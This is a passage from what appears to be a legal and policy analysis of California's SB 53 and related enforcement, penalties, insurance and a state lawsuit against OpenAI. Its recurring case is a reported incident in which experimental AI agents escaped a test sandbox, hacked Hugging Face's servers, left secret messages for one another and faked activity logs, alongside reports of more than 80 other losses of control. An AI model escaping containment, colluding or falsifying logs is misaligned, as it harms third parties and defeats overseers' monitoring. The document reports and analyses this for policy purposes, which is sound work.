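The omission matters more for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. Yet OpenAI kept more freedom to change its tiers for loss of control than for any other risk. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take destructive actions or circumvent controls, but this comparison doesn't show which tier either model belongs in. Tier 2 covers models that can reliably evade detection across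 many kinds of test, and Tier 3 covers models for which monitoring cannot reliably rule out escape from human control. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

The Attorney General might have a better case over what OpenAI did before each release. OpenAI says, without a qualifier like "where appropriate", that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment designed to indicate whether their risks have reached a new tier. It also says, again without a qualifier, that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. And it undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

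The state could demand those documents for all three releases. If they never mention the tiers, OpenAI probably skipped a step in its own framework. If they do, OpenAI left results out of the system cards, although SB 53 requires large developers to summarize publicly the assessments they carry out under their frameworks and the results.

OpenAI could reply that a summary does not have to include the tier, or that its Preparedness Framework evaluations were the required assessment under another name. Both replies are plausible for cyber risk, but the second fails for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework does not cover that risk.

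A judge could decide the case from OpenAI's framework, system cards and internal records, and the state would not have to prove that Astra was dangerous. If the state proved one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI's statement that it is confident of its compliance creates a smaller legal risk, because a false statement could itself be a violation. But the framework's wording gives OpenAI reasonable grounds for its view, so the good-faith exception would probably protect the company.

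The Attorney General does not appear to have announced a finding on either complaint. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The hearing took place about a month before the second complaint.

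### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

Even if the state could prove every fact about the Hugging Face attack, the law might not have required OpenAI to report it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

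| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Whether the attack qualified |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No: nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Probably not: the known harm was far below the statutory scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
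| Deception by a frontier model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputable |

The attack closely resembles the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was much smaller.

The state could argue that any harm from a model escaping control counts as a catastrophic risk materialising, and could cite the act's instruction to construe it liberally. But if any harm were enough, the legislature would have had little reason to add a separate category for losses of control that cause death or injury.

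The injury requirement is easy to miss in summaries of the law. A press release on Wiener's California State Senate website listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The Hugging Face attack was arguably both, but under the final text neither is enough by itself to require a report.

The state has its best argument under the deception category, but *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, treats the attack as outside the law because SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog, likewise describes the category as deception "outside of testing".

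However, the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. As KQED points out, the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Asking a model to attack a practice target is not obviously the same as asking it to deceive the engineers running the test.

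There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to subvert its monitoring. But faking a log can do both, because hiding the cheating also keeps engineers from seeing what the model did.

The state would still have to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could point out that the models had carried out a real cyberattack on their own, while OpenAI could point out that the damage at Hugging Face was limited. Experts would have to estimate whether models that had carried out such an attack were materially more likely to contribute to a disaster of the size the statute covers. The state's case is therefore stronger than press coverage suggests, but far from certain to succeed.

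Snow gave his view before METR published its findings in late August. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves open whether faked logs made this incident reportable.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. KQED observes that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. The public might not learn of even a reportable incident, because developers report to the state, which publishes only anonymised, aggregated information.

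### Wiener's view and the opposing one

Scott Wiener became more critical of the compromise behind SB 53 during 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February he said it was too soon to judge the law. He also predicted that third-party audits, which legislators had left out, could return under California's next governor. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, he told KQED he still thought the law was strong but the work wasn't finished. By September he had told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident because it gave the state "multiple" ways to act.

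He may be right, but liability would not have been automatic under SB 1047. The bill's ban on unsafe release would not have applied to the model involved in the attack, which was unreleased and still in testing. The state would have had to prove that OpenAI broke one of the duties that began before training, and that the breach caused harm or an imminent threat.

But the harm would not have had to be catastrophic, and the models' use of stolen credentials might have helped the state argue that a theft had occurred. SB 1047's yearly audits could also have produced evidence that the state now has to get from OpenAI. Calvin told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start building a system of mandatory audits.

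Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revise it themselves.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI and called for an AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a training method he blamed for the incident.

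Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests. The best defence of a narrow definition is that if they had to report every escape from a test environment, officials could spend their time on harmless escapes and developers could learn to test less aggressively. But a duty to report only escapes that reach another company's systems would avoid most of that burden, and would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make.

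*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 24 August that the company wanted a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from circumventing the company's internal controls.

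These changes would address the kind of conduct seen in the attack without requiring an injury first. But in the wording Engadget quotes, OpenAI does not say that developers should have to tell the state what their monitoring finds. Unless legislators added that duty, a company could detect another attack, record it internally and not have to report it to California.

In early September, Wiener joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, in asking AI companies to negotiate an industry safety pact with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying the pact would not replace government action. They wanted the pact because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

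### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A developer can avoid complaints like the Midas Project's by promising less. If OpenAI had promised to publish a loss-of-control tier for every model, anyone could have shown the violation by reading Astra's system card. OpenAI left itself a defence by writing "where appropriate and practicable" and calling the tiers exploratory. Companies benefit more from such wording when the state punishes broken promises more reliably.

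But a company may want to reassure customers and its own staff, and New York's law will require more detail than California's.

There is little evidence that frameworks have become vaguer since SB 53. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. This shows that some commitments became weaker, but not that they became vaguer. It also doesn't show that SB 53 was the cause, because a company that fears falling behind its competitors has reason to drop a promise to pause even if no state would enforce it.

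OpenAI's use of two documents bears more directly on the law. When OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said the document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI now broke a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the promise was never part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding. The state could respond that OpenAI itself says the two documents together set out its practices.

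OpenAI's new document also serves as a public summary for European regulators. That is an ordinary reason to write a separate document, so its existence doesn't prove that the company was trying to reduce its exposure to penalties. Better evidence would come from comparing each developer's frameworks before and after SB 53, counting the promises an outsider could check, and looking for the same changes at developers the law does not cover.

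Newsom's panel recommended in November that the state set baseline standards. These would reduce the reward for vague promises, because vague wording would not exempt a developer from them. But officials would then have to decide which precautions are good enough, and in 2024 Anthropic doubted that they could.

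## Whether fines and damages can deter very large losses

If the Attorney General proves that a large developer skipped a safety test it had promised in its framework, California can collect at most $1 million for that violation. That may be too little to influence a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Even unlimited damages might not be enough to deter the very largest losses.

### How large a fine has to be

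Economists still use a model of fines that Gary Becker made famous in 1968, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) summarise in *law, public enforcement of*. In this model, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule if it gains more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a 25% chance of paying, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. It would deter a violation that saved the company $100,000, but not one that saved it $1 million.

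The same model gives the fine that would make a company treat harm to other people as its own cost:

Fine = expected harm ÷ chance of paying

Suppose skipping a safety test adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion loss, which is roughly the threshold for catastrophic property damage under SB 53. That adds $10 million in expected harm. If the developer has a 25% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would need to be $40 million for the expected penalty to equal that harm. California's maximum fine is $1 million.

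The calculation also works in reverse, to find how much added risk a $1 million fine can cover:

$1 million × 25% = $250,000

$250,000 ÷ $1 billion = 0.025%

The maximum fine therefore covers the expected harm only if the violation raises the chance of the loss by no more than 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. Publishing a harmless report a week late probably raises it by much less, so a $1 million fine would exceed the expected harm. Hiding a test result that shows a model can help build a weapon could easily raise it by more.

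The 25% figure is an assumption that would be right if the state discovered half of all violations, sued over each one it found and won half its cases. Illinois's audits should raise the chance of discovery, but better detection can't make up for a low maximum penalty. Even if a developer were certain to pay, $1 million would cover only an added risk of 1 in 1,000.

Legal mistakes weaken deterrence further. Suppose the penalty is $1 million and a developer has a 25% chance of ending up in court whether or not it broke the rule. Suppose also that courts wrongly clear 20% of violators and wrongly penalise 10% of developers that obeyed. The expected penalty is then $200,000 for breaking the rule and $25,000 for obeying it, so the developer has only a $175,000 incentive to obey. SB 53 does not precisely define "severity" or "material", which makes both kinds of mistake more likely.

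A low maximum also leaves little room to punish worse conduct more heavily. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper, who needs to face a harsher sentence for murder than for kidnapping to be deterred from killing the victim. Under California's clause, judges are to consider severity, but a developer that conceals a serious danger can't owe more than $1 million for that violation. The total could be higher if a court counted many violations.

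### One million dollars against billions in revenue

California's penalties apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year, and the leading developers earn far more than that. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. These 2026 figures are unaudited.

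The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models, at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, a fast-growing company's maximum lags behind its current revenue.

| Revenue | $1 million as a share | 3% of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
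| California's threshold: $500 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| Anthropic, 2025: $4.59 billion | 0.02% | $138 million |
| Anthropic, nine months to September 2026: $33.24 billion | 0.003% | $997 million |
| OpenAI, annualised: $50 billion | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

The difference in fines could change a decision about a launch. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a developer of that size expected a new model to add 1% to its revenue, delaying the launch by a week for a promised safety test would cost it about $13 million in revenue. With a 25% chance of having to pay, the expected fine for skipping the test would be $250,000 in California and about $250 million under a 3% rule applied to $33 billion in revenue.

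Revenue is an imperfect basis for a fine because a developer with large advertising sales isn't necessarily more dangerous than a smaller rival. SB 1047's maximum penalty, which rose with the cost of training, had a similar weakness. But a fine tied to revenue at least rises with what a company might gain by launching early.

New York's maximum fine of $3 million for later violations makes little difference when losses are very large. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". But heavier fines can discourage useful work, because they may be imposed by mistake.

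### Reputation, contracts and investors

Defenders of small fines can reply that developers have more to fear from other consequences than from the fine itself. A lawsuit by the state would attract bad publicity, might drive customers away, and could force the company to hand over internal documents, which injured people could then use in larger claims. Some contracts also require a developer to cover another party's losses. Anthropic's prospectus discloses such indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

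These losses could be far larger than the fine. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026. If news of a violation lowered its share price by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.3 billion. The seven founders, who own about 10% of the company, would lose about $130 million of that. A 25% chance of a $1.3 billion loss has an expected cost of $325 million, enough to make up for the low fine in most of the examples above.

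Investors punish some kinds of misconduct more than others. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators had accused of misreporting their finances. They estimated that the companies lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's 2005 study of environmental violations found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so there was little sign of reputational damage. The results probably differ because misreporting cheats a company's own investors, while pollution mostly hurts people with no connection to the company.

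Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 on news that the Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion settlement over its privacy practices. The rise suggests that even a fine equal to about 9% of a company's previous-year revenue need not alarm investors. It doesn't prove that they ignored the misconduct, because they had expected a large penalty and many were probably relieved that the uncertainty was over.

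A developer that hid a dangerous test result could be misleading its investors as well as endangering strangers, so its share price might fall sharply if the result came out. Most other violations of the state laws look more like pollution, which mainly harms people who have no dealings with the company.

Anthropic's stock market listing also suggests that warnings of danger don't deter investors. Its prospectus had about 94 pages of risk factors, including one that its models might take harmful actions on their own, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors reportedly still ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price. Investors may have decided that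 the likely profits outweighed the risk, but nobody knows how they would react to a proven violation of a safety law.

Shareholders also have limited influence. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote, so unhappy investors can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, however much damage the company does.

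### Debts too large to pay

A company also can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the deterrent effect of damages as well as fines. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court could award. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident that would cost $100,000 as one that would cost $30,000, because either one would take everything they have.

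Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets and no insurance is about to release a model that has a 0.3% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. A precaution costing $100 million would reduce the chance to 0.2%.

| | Society as a whole | The developer, if liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Value of reducing the chance by 0.1 percentage points | $500 million | $50 million |
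| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Is the precaution worth taking? | Yes | No |

The precaution is worth five times what it costs, but the developer would save money by skipping it. Raising the damages from $500 billion to $5 trillion would not change this, because the developer would still lose only $50 billion.

Shavell found that negligence law reduces this problem, which counts against Weil's proposal for strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if a catastrophe follows. If it skips the precaution, it faces a 0.3% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected cost of $150 million, so it would spend the $100 million on the precaution.

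That result assumes a careless developer must pay for any catastrophe that follows. In a negligence case, victims also have to show that the precaution would have prevented the harm, and the precaution would remove only a third of the original risk. If courts could perfectly identify the catastrophes it would have prevented, the developer's expected saving would fall back to $50 million, and the developer would again leave the precaution out.

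The problem is less severe for losses near the statutory threshold of $1 billion. Anthropic could pay for a loss of that size. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. A $500 billion loss would be nearly four times that amount, and victims might have to compete with other creditors. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

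A developer worth more than a trillion dollars could try to sell new shares to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. But its market value depends on the profits investors expect, and the catastrophe could wipe out much of those profits. Still, the high share price before a catastrophe gives shareholders more to lose than the company's cash.

### Fining the dangerous act

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a state can avoid much of this problem by penalising a dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. The expected harm from an act is smaller than the harm itself, so a company is more likely to be able to pay a penalty based on it.

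In the example, leaving out the precaution adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $500 billion loss, so the expected harm is $500 million. If the developer has a 25% chance of paying, the right fine would be $2 billion, which a developer with $50 billion could afford. A large enough fine could deter the developer even though damages could not.

The $2 billion fine would be hard to set accurately because someone would have to estimate the added risk beforehand, whereas a court can often count the cost of a disaster after it happens. If the added risk were actually 0.01 percentage points, the right fine would be $200 million. Weil's punitive damages for near misses depend on the same kind of estimate.

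California's maximum would be much too low under either estimate. The EU's would come closer: 3% of $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

A state could require developers to buy insurance, as most states require of drivers. If premiums equaled the expected loss, a developer would pay for the risk every year, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself. For a 0.2% annual chance of a $500 billion loss, a company with $50 billion could afford the premium, which would be $1 billion a year before the insurer's own costs and profit.

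Shavell compares this with requiring companies to hold minimum assets. A rule allowing only companies with $500 billion in assets to train frontier models would guarantee more money for victims, but it would exclude a developer that could easily pay the $1 billion premium. It would also favour the largest technology companies whether or not they were more careful.

Insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge careless companies more, a point Shavell (2005) makes about compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. If the insurer can't tell whether a developer skips tests, compulsory insurance may make the developer less careful, because the insurer's money is at stake instead of the developer's.

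Insurers often run simulated tests before selling AI cover, which amounts to an audit of the technology, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Monitoring how a developer uses unreleased models from day to day is harder than running these tests. Insurers also have few past losses to learn from, and Econofact lists the lack of reliable data as one reason they doubt that they can cover large AI losses.

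### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. In October 2025, Insurance Journal carried a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.06% of a $500 billion loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry lacked "enough capacity" for companies that develop models.

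OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, which is an insurance company that a business creates to cover its own risks. A captive can keep money available for victims, but it doesn't increase the developer's total funds. Anthropic has used some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

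Insurance remained scarce in October 2026. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offered a policy that covered errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident.

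Insurers worry less about one enormous claim than about thousands arriving together. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports Kalinich's view that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But insurance normally works because most policyholders don't have accidents at the same time, and a fault in one widely used model could harm customers of thousands of businesses on the same day, all of which could then file claims.

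Insurers have also begun to limit what they cover for businesses that merely use AI. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three:

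- one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes wrongs such as defamation;
- one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the policy that deals with products and finished work.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and nobody yet knows how many insurers will do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding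 AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere.

New insurance policies written for AI may fill some of the gaps, but Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Developers can't fully explain any frontier model, so a black-box exclusion could leave them with little coverage.

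A state requirement that each developer carry $10 billion of insurance would probably act as a ban today, because nobody sells that much coverage. A $300 million requirement might be feasible. That coverage would pay for many ordinary accidents but would barely change developers' incentives to prevent a catastrophe.

### The nuclear industry's shared fund

The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident at a power plant. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now combines private insurance with contributions from every reactor owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, explains the scheme in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

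Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more, every owner contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, including owners whose plants had nothing to do with the accident. The scheme covers 95 reactors:

$158 million × 95 reactors = about $15 billion

The first $500 million and the industry's contributions total about $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge on the contributions could raise that to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay more.

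Owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which helps victims. But victims could wait more than six years for the full $158 million per reactor, because an owner doesn't have to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

No accident has yet drawn on the shared contributions. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the Japanese public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

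Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Like limited assets, it also weakens deterrence, because a reactor owner has no more financial reason to prevent a $90 billion accident than a $50 billion one. Sharing the cost among owners could partly make up for this by giving each a reason to care about safety at other plants.

A shared fund would be harder to build for frontier AI because so few companies could contribute. If eight developers each promised $2 billion, the fund would total $16 billion. That is roughly the size of the nuclear scheme, but only about 3% of a $500 billion loss. To cover the whole loss, each developer would have to promise $62.5 billion, more than the developer in the earlier example owns.

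Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover losses above a certain amount. That would help victims, but unless the government charged developers for the risk, taxpayers would bear more of the cost and developers would have no stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### Making other people liable

A legislature could make investors or parent companies pay when a developer can't. Shavell thinks this works best when those parties have money of their own and some control over the developer's conduct. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so they could pay far more than a small start-up's backers. But if the law made every investor liable, those with no influence over the developer would have a strong reason not to invest.

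Executives have more direct control. Polinsky and Shavell argue that fines are usually better than prison because they cost society less, but that prison can be worthwhile when the harm is large enough and a fine has already taken all of someone's wealth. An executive can be imprisoned for years even if the company has little money left.

Under federal nuclear law, the government covers the accident liability of contractors that operate Department of Energy nuclear facilities, but it can still fine them for safety violations. Their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for "knowingly and willfully" breaking nuclear safety rules.

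The penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois apply to the developer, not to its executives. Personal penalties could matter most for decisions that a few people make, such as whether to launch a model before its tests are complete. But if executives were liable only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason to avoid learning about them. Requiring executives to certify each year that the developer had run the tests it promised would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

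Insurance could weaken personal liability too. Companies usually buy directors-and-officers insurance, which protects executives against many claims over their work, but the insurer Berkley introduced a broad AI exclusion for these policies in 2025. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse cover over a safety problem the company had reported internally under the voluntary White House accord. That might make executives take safety problems more seriously, but it could also discourage staff from writing them down.

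### Orders to stop

A court order can prevent a loss that nobody could afford to pay for. If a judge stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model, the developer's ability to pay damages doesn't matter. An order can also cost a developer far more than a fine. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would lose about $1.3 billion if it couldn't make sales for a week.

Shavell's analysis of safety regulation applies here. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. Requiring the company to take a precaution solves this problem, but only if officials know which precaution to require. An unnecessary requirement could keep a useful product from millions of people.

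SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a civil penalty, so a California attorney general who wants to stop a dangerous release has to rely on another law. The timing of a court order matters most for developers that publish their models' weights, because a court can make the company stop distributing them but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

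## Whether general law can do the work: California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. Public nuisance law, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872, lets the state stop unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. If these laws already cover dangerous AI development, California may have little need for special penalties.

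### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). About seven weeks later he filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls; and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later.

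The state's investigation had produced little, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because its lawyers can question engineers under oath and demand internal records, and a judge can penalise the company for refusing.

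Neither the UCL nor SB 53 requires an attorney general to sue, and California has a financial interest in its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, that money helps turn a state deficit into a surplus. Enforcement under either law depends on an elected official who is willing to confront companies this important to the state's finances.

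### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its released models have, and tested the experimental models in an environment they could escape. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

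The state presents the attack as part of a pattern. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. One alleged incident involved non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have affected nobody outside OpenAI.

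The state also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. NPR reports that he also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

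OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press, he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These steps help OpenAI argue against a court order more than they help it answer the allegations about what happened before July. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents during that earlier period in ways its own researchers considered important.

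### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

To win under the UCL, the state need only prove that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A judge will decide the case, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury when the government sues for civil penalties under this law.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks almost any other law, and the UCL adds its own remedies for the violation. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. A caption doesn't have to list every law a plaintiff relies on, but the accounts by the Associated Press, NPR and IBTimes UK don't mention SB 53 as a basis for the claim either, so it is unconfirmed whether the state is using SB 53 to show that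 OpenAI acted unlawfully.

Some of the allegations would fit SB 53, which forbids large developers to depart from their published frameworks or to mislead the public about following them. Bonta alleges something close to both. But OpenAI's framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with SB 53, and California has not named that company as a defendant. Florida did when it sued OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land. California's omission is only weak evidence that SB 53 is not central to its case, because the state could still add OpenAI OpCo as one of the unnamed "Does".

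A UCL claim based on a violation of SB 53 would carry the UCL's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. To seek more, the Attorney General would have to sue under SB 53 itself.

The state could instead argue that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. That law mostly punishes people who *knowingly* enter a computer system without permission, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. Assembly Bill 316 stops OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the state must still prove knowledge if the underlying law requires it. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because a public nuisance is itself unlawful and the state doesn't have to show that anyone intended the break-in.

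A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed its statements or that anyone lost money. This makes the UCL broader than SB 53's rule on false statements, which covers only certain subjects and has a good-faith exception.

OpenAI might argue that the First Amendment protects what it told the public about safety. Nike tried a similar defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a UCL case over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A claim that OpenAI constantly monitored its tests would be similar to Nike's statements, but a prediction that AI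 will benefit humanity would not. A general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague to be false.

**Unfair** is the vaguest term, and California's appeal courts disagree about how to define it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to show that the practice offends a policy in an existing law. OpenAI's tests were useful because a developer needs to know whether its model can hack before releasing it. But the company could have run the same tests with better isolation and monitoring, so the state can argue that omitting those precautions had little value to anyone except OpenAI.

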